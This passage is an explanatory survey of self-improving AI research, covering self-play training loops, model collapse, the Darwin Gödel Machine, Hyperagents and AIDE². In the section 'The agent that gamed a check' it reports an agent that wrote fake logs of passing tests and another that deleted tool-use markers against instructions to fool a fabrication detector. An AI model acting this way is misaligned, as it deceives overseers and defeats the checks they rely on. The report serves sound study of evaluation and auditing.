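The two markers differ by 8 to 14 points, so the true accuracy of the labels is uncertain, but both show a steep decline. The problems got harder, as intended. The Solver from the first round scored 59 per cent on that round's problems and 47 per cent on the third round's.

More than four fifths of the total gain came in the first round. Every round uses the same number of training steps and candidate problems, but the score rose by 5.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points in the first three rounds and then fell by 2.6 in the fourth. Gaining a point may be harder at 48 than at 43, but Sunehag's recursive gain would not produce this pattern.

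Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights got worse after the first round, when about 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion model was still improving when only about half of its labels were right. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its own biases. In line with this, a version in which one model played both roles peaked in the first round, and only a third of its labels were right by round three.

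The loop can still be useful as preparation for training on human-labelled problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.99 after that training alone, and 51.34 when two rounds of R-Zero came first.

### Why the gains stop

In 2024, a year before either system appeared, Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind examined learning in a closed system, one that receives no new data from outside. He argued in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that an agent in such a system can master any skill if its feedback is informative and matches what people want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing power. So even with unlimited computing power, a loop can fail if its feedback is misleading or its problems cover too little. Experiments from 2026 show both kinds of failure.

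R-Zero's feedback comes from the model's agreement with itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards of this kind, along with rewards based on the model's confidence, and concludes that all such methods sharpen the model, that is, strengthen preferences it already has.

Sharpening can look like learning at first, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model attempts ten problems many times each, and gives its most common answer to each problem 60 per cent of the time. That answer is right on seven problems. On the other three, the model gives the right answer in 20 per cent of attempts. Average accuracy is 48 per cent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70 per cent, even though the most common answer to each problem hasn't changed. The model also stops producing occasional right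 answers to the other three problems, so a later round of training has none to reinforce. If the next problems are harder and the most common answer is usually wrong, the same process lowers accuracy.

He et al. found that performance rose and then fell with every method of this kind they tested. The model's initial tendencies determined when the fall came, and engineering choices made little difference. Training on small, specialised sets of problems avoided the collapse, so these methods may suit brief adaptation to a particular task better than open-ended improvement.

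Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of problems can matter even more than whether the reward comes from outside the model. They built a loop like Absolute Zero in which a model predicts what Python programs will print. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, while in others almost anything the proposer wrote could enter the training set. They also varied whether the solver's reward came from the interpreter or from agreement among the solver's 16 answers.

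With the filter, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 0.01, even when the interpreter supplied the answers, because the proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays numbers. These programs had no stable answer for the solver to learn. Solvers rewarded for agreement instead failed by giving the same wrong answer every time, which earned full reward, within about 200 steps. Giving the proposer access to the interpreter made this failure worse, because the proposer then wrote clean, well-structured tasks on which the solver could settle into uniform answers sooner.

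Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than reward design. However, their filter relies on the interpreter, so the runs with the agreement reward were still grounded, but earlier in the loop. A second experiment supports this reading. In a toy language where every valid program evaluates to exactly one whole number, solvers with the interpreter's reward stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53 without any filter, while those with the agreement reward fell to 0.38 or 0.18. R-Zero has no outside check at either point, since it uses the same vote to filter problems and to reward answers.

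The failure can be hard to notice. When the filter let through 5 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 at 20 per cent, but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent. Even after that collapse, the average over a broader set of tests was slightly above its starting level.

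A loop with good feedback can still have poor coverage. With the strict filter, the model in Pu's loop learned quickly for 160 steps, more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, and then hardly at all. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks were both valid and of suitable difficulty.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with nearly perfect feedback. The model proved theorems in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step of a proof. When the problem-setter's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the problem-setter learned to write long statements joining many alternatives with "or". More than 80 per cent of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original ones. The solver found proofs that Lean accepted, but practising on these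 theorems did not help it much with the ones the researchers cared about.

The solver can lose variety too. Under one common training method, its attempts at each theorem became almost identical, so it proved the theorem either every time or never. The problem-setter received no reward in either case and stopped learning. Absolute Zero's proposer also gets no reward when the solver always or never succeeds.

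Bailey and colleagues kept the loop going by giving the model a fixed list of 3,323 target theorems to prove. For each target the solver had not yet proved, the problem-setter wrote an easier, related theorem. Another copy of the model, called the Guide, scored these theorems for relevance and clarity, and the problem-setter's reward was that score multiplied by a score for difficulty. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. It also solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets never solved.

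The human-made targets seem to explain more of this success than the Guide does. Without the Guide, the projected long-run share of solved theorems fell only from 67.1 to 65.5 per cent, a drop not much larger than the estimate's margin of about 1.1 points. When the problem-setter had neither the Guide nor the targets, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Bailey and colleagues had also refined the Guide's instructions by reading bad theorems from the problem-setter and adding rules against them. The loop runs without people, but a good deal of human judgement went into it beforehand.

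Another option is to stop before the decline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth, one later than in the original experiment, and four common warning signs, including the variety of the model's wording, did not reveal the decline. Wang and colleagues instead train a small language model on one round's problems and answers and measure how much worse it predicts those of the next:

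Cₜ = ℓ(Dₜ) − ℓ(Dₜ₋₁)

Here Dₜ is the data from round t, and ℓ is the small model's average prediction error after training on Dₜ₋₁. When C is near zero, the new round contains little that the previous one did not. In their run, C reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak and six before the sustained decline. They recommend stopping when C stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. But C also counts new mistakes as novelty, so a loop that produced increasingly varied nonsense could score well.

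### Model collapse and the weight of outside data

Training a model on its own output can also degrade it outside self-play. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, which they observed when they trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare features of the original data disappeared first, and eventually the output bore little resemblance to that data.

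Sampling is part of the cause. If one sentence in a thousand contains a certain expression, and the next model learns from a sample of a thousand sentences, the chance that the sample lacks the expression is about 37 per cent. Once the expression is gone, it can't come back. Zenil and colleagues give the general rule for the simplest case, in which each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N items from the one before. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random items differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With samples of 100, about 37 per cent of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

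In self-play, a model's outputs become less diverse because the reward encourages it to repeat whatever works. This narrowing, often called diversity collapse, has a different cause from model collapse, in which the copying process loses rare material by accident, but a self-play loop can suffer from both.

Later research showed that model collapse depends on how generated data is used in training. In the studies that Zenil and colleagues review, the damage occurs mainly when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Adding the generated data to the real data instead can prevent this damage, and correcting the generated data before training can stabilise the loop. Results on mixtures of real and generated data are also reassuring, under stated conditions. These findings are consistent with Shumailov's because they concern different loops.

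A formula from Zenil and colleagues shows how much real data a loop of this kind needs. Let P be the distribution of the real data and Qₜ the model's distribution after t rounds. In round t, outside data receive the weight αₜ and the model's own output receives the rest:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Each round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − αₜ. After t rounds, the fraction of the initial error that is left is

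βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

If a word makes up 10 per cent of real text but 20 per cent of the model's, a round with α = 0.1 reduces the model's figure to 19 per cent. After 20 such rounds, the figure is about 11.2 per cent. The table, which counts rounds from t = 0, compares this constant weight with two that shrink over time.

| Weight of outside data in round t | Weight in the 20th round | Sum of weights over 20 rounds | Error left after 20 rounds | Error left in the long run |
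|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.0 | 12% | none |
| 1/(t + 2) | 4.8% | 2.6 | 5% | none |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 0.2% | 0.6 | 52% | 50% |

The weight 1/(t + 2) starts at a half and falls towards zero, yet it eventually removes all the error. It corresponds to a laboratory adding the same amount of real data every round and discarding none, so each batch is a smaller share of a growing dataset. After the first round, the mixture is half real data and half output from the original model. After the second it is two thirds real, and after the twentieth it is 20 parts real to one part original output. The constant weight removes error more slowly at first, but leaves less from the 34th round onwards.

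With weights of 1/(t + 2)², the corrections shrink too quickly to remove the initial error. Even if the loop runs forever, the weights add up to only about 0.64, and half of the error remains. As long as no round uses only outside data, the error disappears in the long run exactly when the sum of the weights grows without limit. A small share of outside data in the latest round is therefore not alarming in itself, because the result depends on the shares in all rounds.

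The formula assumes that the real distribution stays the same and that the model reproduces each mixture perfectly. Random sampling adds new errors every round, so the samples also have to be large enough. For the weight 1/(t + 2), Zenil and colleagues show that it is enough for the sample size to grow with the square of the number of rounds. Their result gives a sufficient amount of grounding for this simplified case, but the minimum that a real loop needs is unknown.

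### Grounding that adds no data

Once training begins, Absolute Zero and R-Zero both give outside data a weight of zero. Absolute Zero still gained ten points, although the formula implies that neither system should reduce its initial error. The formula doesn't cover this gain because it describes models that learn by imitation. As Zenil and colleagues point out, a model that imitates its predecessor perfectly is identical to it, so any improvement has to come from another criterion. In Absolute Zero, that criterion is the interpreter's verdict on what the model writes. R-Zero has no interpreter but gives outside data the same weight, so the weight cannot distinguish the two loops.

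A rule's influence can't be measured by its share of the training data, because one rule applies to any number of cases. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but they decide the result of every game a program plays against itself. As the program plays more games, the rules' share of the data shrinks toward zero, while their effect on each game stays the same. Similarly, a proof checker may reject nine of every ten proofs a model writes without adding any text to the training set.

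A rule corrects only the errors it covers, however. Lean correctly accepted the proofs of those long "or" theorems, but it does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. For errors that a check does cover, how often it rejects the model's answers might be more informative than the share of outside data. An outside check in R-Zero's fourth round would have rejected about 58 per cent of the labels, judging by Gemini's answers. The loop had no such check, and it rewarded the Solver for matching the labels.

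## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model stays frozen while a coding agent built on it edits its own scaffold, the software around the model, much as the invented bug-fixing agent does. The self-play loops instead changed the model's weights and left the scaffold alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name "Gödel Machine" from Schmidhuber but replaced his proofs with tests on programming tasks. "Darwin" refers to evolution, because the system keeps a population of agents and derives new ones from many of them.

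The design depends on the assumption that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code should also get better at rewriting itself, since rewriting an agent is a programming job. If that holds, a benchmark of ordinary bugs measures both skills.

### One round

A run starts with an archive that contains a single, deliberately simple agent. It has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Each round has five steps:

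1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Diagnose.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. **Modify.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
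4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the best children attempt another 140.
5. **Store.** The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The draw in step 1 gives each agent a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the fraction of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the first agent has four working children, its weight is 0.1, and it is less likely to be selected as a parent than a childless agent that solves 40 per cent of the tasks, which has a weight of 0.27.

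A lucky score affects how often a child agent becomes a parent and which agent looks best at the end, but unlike in the bug-fixing agent's loop, it doesn't decide whether the child survives.

### Eighty rounds in 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects that people have checked are solvable. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and the best one solved 50 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

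The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so its scores don't show what coding agents can do now. Even at the time, the best agent only matched OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent that solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks. Comparing the first agent with the best one is still useful because both ran on the same model.

The edits were sensible and rather ordinary. The agent gained the ability to view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file. It began to retry when a fix was empty or changed only the tests. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. Twice in the best agent's lineage, at rounds 4 and 56, a child scored below its parent, and a later descendant outscored them both.

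Part of the measured gain came from selecting agents by their scores on the same tasks. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The first agent scored about the same on the full benchmark, but the best agent scored only 30.7 per cent, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The SWE-bench score of 50 per cent is not corrected for this, because it comes from tasks used in the search.

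One run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. That is $275 for each of the 80 children, or roughly $540 for each child that entered the archive. Testing probably accounted for most of the cost, since one pass through 60 tasks cost about $350. Running 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini, a cheaper model, cost $5.

### How much of the gain was recursive?

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues switched them off one at a time.

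| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive kept, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

With the first agent writing every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents write the edits added another 11, so most of the gain did not depend on the agents becoming better at editing. The archive mattered more, since self-modification without it gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Without an archive, an agent damaged by a bad edit has to write the next one, because the system has no earlier version to go back to.

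The 11 points matter most for recursion because they suggest that later agents were better at making improvements. A separate count supports this, since 51 per cent of child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent wrote every edit.

Still, this comparison falls short of the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend, partly because the budgets were unequal. Both versions ran for 80 rounds, but the one with the fixed improver cost less, about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 10-point gap on Polyglot is large compared with that spread, but the gap on SWE-bench can't be checked in the same way because no repeat runs are reported for it.

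### Do the edits work with other models?

An edited scaffold might work well only with the model it evolved with, so Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with other models. They also tested each agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on.

| Where the agent evolved | Where they tested it | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
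| | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on SWE-bench than its predecessor with the original scaffold, but it solved three times as many tasks with the evolved one. An assessor who had tested it only with the original scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

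Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements are general. This seems fair for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench but too strong for the one that evolved on Polyglot, which gained little more than a point with either Claude model. Perhaps its edits made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

### The agent that gamed a check

The tests grounded the loop, but what the agents wrote was not always trustworthy. Sakana AI, which built the system with the University of British Columbia, describes in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* an agent that wrote a log of passing tests without running any. The false log then became part of the model's input, and the agent continued as if its change had passed.

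In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce such fabrications. The scaffold recorded a marker whenever a tool really ran, and a detection program used the markers to score each agent out of 2. One agent reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting made-up tool output. Another reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. The agent still produced fabrications, but the program no longer detected them.

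The agent could neither see nor edit the detection program, but it could game the check by editing the code that produced the program's evidence. A fixed evaluator therefore offers little protection if the system under test writes the records that the evaluator reads. The researchers discovered the trick because the archive stores every code change. The agent gamed the check more often when they did not hide the detection program.

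### Moving the line between editable and fixed

The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model, the tests, or the procedure that maintained the archive and chose parents. They also could not change the diagnosis procedure in step 2, whose instructions were specific to programming.

The most similar system is the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison described in April 2025, a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is also a single agent that solves programming tasks and edits its own code. The main difference is that it builds on the best version so far, a rule imitated by the variant in the last row of the ablation table. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, while Live-SWE-agent,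 also later, changes its own tools during a task.

*Hyperagents*, from March 2026, made the improvement procedure itself editable, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's central assumption, that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code, fails outside programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not thereby get better at editing code. A hyperagent therefore combines a solver, which does the task, with an improver, which writes the changes and can rewrite both the solver and itself. There is no longer a hand-written diagnosis, and at first the improver's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

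On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and were right on 71 per cent of unseen papers. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to this task reached 59 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on this task.

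One of the experiments comes close to a swap test. The researchers took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot training and had them improve an agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver ran for 50 rounds without being modified. Starting from the same basic solver, the median gain was zero with the original improver and 62 percentage points with the evolved ones. Transferring an evolved solver without its improver gained only 10 points. The evolved improvers had acquired, among other things, a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

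This is better evidence of an improved improver than the Darwin Gödel Machine provides, but part of the 62-point gain came from fixing a formatting error that had given the basic solver a score of zero. Equal numbers of rounds also don't guarantee equal budgets, because an evolved agent can call the language model more often. When the improvers were free to keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience progressed faster, but their final score of 64 per cent was not significantly higher than the 61 per cent reached by those without it.

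Those runs used a fixed rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule, starting from random choice. They reinvented standard methods for balancing promising candidates against neglected ones. Runs with the agents' rules averaged 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-written rule, but none of the differences was significant. *Hyperagents* also reports that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the tests never changed.

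*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) takes the next step of letting the tests change, by developing agents and their evaluators together. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against others that are evolving too. An evaluator that becomes more demanding as the agents improve could keep giving useful feedback after a fixed test would have stopped doing so.

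This approach gives up a common yardstick. Agent and evaluator could drift together, so that scores rise while performance on outside tasks stays flat. Something similar happened with R-Zero's majority answers. Showing progress in such a system requires some tasks that neither the agent nor the evaluator can alter. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, published by a University of Cambridge team in July 2026, describes the work as preliminary and says that longer searches are needed to find out how far it scales.

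### The frozen-weight ceiling

The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* both keep the language model frozen. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ask how far a loop can go with a frozen model, and whether a frozen model is a sign that the loop is safe.

Suppose that a score V measures the quality of a system's work, that V₀ is the starting score, and that no reachable result can score above B. If ηₜ is the gain in round t and no round makes things worse, then

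η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If the score starts at 0.2 and cannot exceed 0.6, the total gain is at most 0.4, however long the loop runs. At most 8 rounds can gain 0.05 or more, and at most 40 can gain 0.01 or more. If the gains start at 0.2 and halve each round, they add up to 0.4, and the score approaches 0.6 without reaching it. If they start at 0.1 and shrink by a tenth each round, they would add up to 1, more than the 0.4 available, so this pattern cannot continue indefinitely.

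Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic is elementary. It limits the total gain, so the gains have to fade eventually, but each one need not be smaller than the last. A system could stay near 0.3 for fifty rounds and then jump to 0.5 without violating the inequality.

A rewritten scaffold could cause such a jump. Suppose that with its present tools the agent can reach at most 0.35. Its gains fade near that level, and an observer might conclude that the loop has finished. Then the agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. It can now check fixes it couldn't check before, which raises its best reachable score to 0.5 without any change to the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, since a sharper tool extends what the hands can do without making them more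 dexterous.

This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of results a frozen model can reach. The second is that each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues present these as assumptions, without proof. If both hold, progress with a frozen model must eventually level off, but it need not be steady until then.

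The claim of an ultimate ceiling is the harder of the two to accept. Any benchmark trivially has one, because nobody can solve more than 100 per cent of the tasks, but open-ended work may have no highest score. The boundary of the "scaffold" is also unclear. An agent that can write and run any program could in principle train a second model and call it as a tool. The original weights would then no longer limit the system in any useful sense, even though they hadn't changed.

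Running more agents does not by itself raise the limit on what a system can achieve. If a system picks the best of several agents' answers, it reaches that limit sooner but can do no better than the best agent could. A majority vote can do better than any single agent, but it gets every task right only if fewer than half the agents fail on each one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 workers built from two models of the same family. A majority failed on 23 of 55 tasks, and every round included at least one task that all of them failed. Workers built from different companies' models might share fewer failures, but nobody has yet measured this on these tasks.

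### What the data leave open

The paper's data cover agents revising code they have written, not rewriting their own scaffold. In one experiment, two Claude models had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. After the first attempt, the stronger model's average gains fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, while the weaker model's fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033.

A ceiling would produce that pattern, but other causes could too. The loop stopped working on a bug once the fix passed, so solved bugs contributed zeros to the later averages, and the bugs that remained were the harder ones. The experiment also shows that an evaluator can easily be wrong. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried their scoring program on 50 fixes known to be correct, it rejected 23. They repaired the two most common faults and chose a new set of tasks before running the comparison.

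They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of altered code fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools arrived show a decline of the same shape. People tend to make large changes early and polish later, so the pattern can occur without a ceiling.

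The Darwin Gödel Machine's score more than doubled with the weights frozen, but the score alone doesn't show whether the new scaffold widened the reachable set by letting the agent fix bugs it could never have fixed before. The score measures how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt, so it also rises when the agent gets more reliable at fixing bugs that were already within reach. Suppose the first agent would fix a certain bug in one attempt out of 20, and the evolved agent fixes it in one out of two. The score would rise a great deal, even though the first agent would have had a 99 per cent chance of fixing the bug at least once in 100 attempts.

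Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could, though they have not run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

- no tools
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to search and retrieve code as well
- the ability to write new tools during a run and keep them

Every agent would face the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in many attempts. If their hypothesis is right, coverage should level off under each of the first three scaffolds, and at a higher level when a new tool lets the agent solve more tasks. Only an agent that writes its own tools should be able to raise that level during a run. If coverage is the same under all four, these scaffolds do not extend the range of tasks the model can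 solve, and checking the model alone would be enough for them.

### Auditing the scaffold as well as the weights

AI companies already test models with good scaffolds under their safety frameworks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object that a new assessment usually follows a training event, such as a finished training run or a jump in computing power. An agent that rewrites its scaffold between assessments would not trigger a new one. They want auditors to monitor whether a scaffold is extending itself.

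The Darwin Gödel Machine supports this proposal even if the theory of the ceiling is wrong. The agent went from solving a fifth of the tasks to solving half, but the weights of its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change, so inspecting them would not have revealed the improvement. But the evolved agent only matched OpenHands, so an assessor who had already tested the model in that scaffold could have roughly predicted its performance. Self-written scaffolds are a greater concern when they outperform every scaffold the assessors have tried.

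A full assessment after every edit would be impractical, since an agent can rewrite a file in minutes and a single pass through 60 tasks cost $350. Growth in the reachable set is necessary but not sufficient for escaping diminishing returns, so a rule that reacted to all growth would raise many false alarms. Auditors could concentrate on edits that give an agent a lasting new tool or access to new resources. They could also reassess after any edit to the code that produces the evaluator's evidence, given the case of the agent that removed its markers.

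## AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites a research agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine used bug-fixing as a stand-in for skill at rewriting agents. AIDE², built by Weco AI, starts from an agent whose ordinary task, improving programs by trial and error, is closer to self-improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one such research agent rewrote the code of another for eight days without human intervention.

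### A search over programs inside a search over agents

The inner loop is a research agent working on a task. It receives a working program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model the program trains, and builds a tree of modified programs. It can draft a new approach, debug a program that crashed, or improve one that runs. Once it has spent a fixed sum of money on language model calls and running its programs, it chooses one program to submit.

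The outer loop searches over versions of that agent, and each step goes as follows:

1. The outer-loop agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one so far.
2. The rewritten agent works on every task in a fixed set, with the same budget per task as all the others.
3. The system scores the programs it hands in on private data, which the agent never sees.
4. If the average private score beats the best so far, the next step starts from the rewritten agent.

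The grade of an agent a is that average:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

T is the number of tasks, and each r is the private score on one task, averaged over several independent runs. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, devising heuristics for programming contest problems where the goal is a good solution instead of a perfect one, and improving the scaffolds of other AI agents. Srikanth and colleagues mixed them so that generally useful methods would score higher than tricks that suit a single task.

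The outer loop could rewrite how the agent chooses its next program, what it remembers, and which program it submits. People fixed the tasks, the grading, the budgets, the rule that the highest grade wins, and both language models. The outer-loop agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, which, at these budgets, did at least as well as the more expensive models tested. With the budget and model fixed, a higher grade had to come from using the same money better.

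### Why the scores are private

The inner agent sees a public score for each program while it works. The best of many public scores probably overstates how good the program is, either through luck or because the program fits the public data too closely, and scoring on private data reveals both problems. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the best agent on public scores, so a loop that used public scores would have counted them as improvements.

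However, the grades are hidden only from the inner agent. The outer-loop agent reads them, and the loop keeps the highest of up to a hundred grades, so that grade needs the same kind of outside audit as the bug-fixing agent's best score.

The agents also had some influence over the private scoring. On one task, the scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single one failed, and the final version of the agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. But the repair means that the agent's code could affect how its own evaluation ran, the same weakness that let an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine remove its markers. Some of the final rise in the grade may also come from points previously lost to the crash.

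### Seven accepted rewrites

The loop accepted seven of the 99 rewrites proposed in eight days, the last at step 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scores 0.749 on the same measure. On average, each accepted rewrite took about 14 proposals and 27 hours. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Those counts are weak evidence by themselves. Under the assumptions of Chen, Zhu and Zheng's calculation, a loop that tries 99 worthless edits would still accept seven or more in about one run in nine. Many of the real rewrites were clearly worse than the version they were meant to replace, which makes lucky acceptances rarer than the calculation implies, but several rejected ones fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, which is within the noise. A lucky score also does more damage in AIDE², where all later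 rewrites build on the accepted version, than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which kept an archive of weaker agents to return to.

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, searches differently from the first, AIDE₀. AIDE₀ always works on its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts can descend from a single early draft. AIDE₈₅ labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and divides its effort between strategies that have done well and ones it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also continues the best program under a different strategy.

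AIDE₀ also copies the whole history of its attempts into its prompts, while AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary. By the end of a run, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were typically 7 times smaller than AIDE₀'s on one test benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others, which can leave room for more attempts. When at least 15 per cent of its programs crash, AIDE₈₅ adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompt.

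Other parts of the code do nothing useful. One new rule penalises suspiciously high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the test runs, it never changed which program the agent submitted. They can't say which of the accumulated changes produce the gains, and they expect the complexity to make the agent harder to use in a product.

### Eight days against two years

Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench uses programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench uses data-science competitions, and FML-Bench uses research code from several areas of machine learning. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem the selection tasks did not include. The margins are one standard error.

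| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | FML-Bench (improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇, best after 50 steps | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅, the final agent | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
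| Human-tuned agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat AIDE₀ everywhere, so the loop found real improvements. The results against the human-tuned agent are more mixed. The final agent matches it on FML-Bench, and leads on MLE-Bench by about the size of the uncertainty. The final agent has a large and clear lead on ALE-Bench, but the human-tuned agent does no better than AIDE₀ there. Two years of engineering had apparently brought no improvement on such problems, at least with this model and budget. The weather result rests on one task and three runs per agent. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes in all three runs, while each of the other two agents found something comparable in at most one.

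Comparing eight days with two years also understates the human contribution. The human-tuned agent, running on a stronger model, wrote all 99 rewrites. The eight-day run therefore depended on the two years of human tuning, as well as on the tasks and grading that people had prepared.

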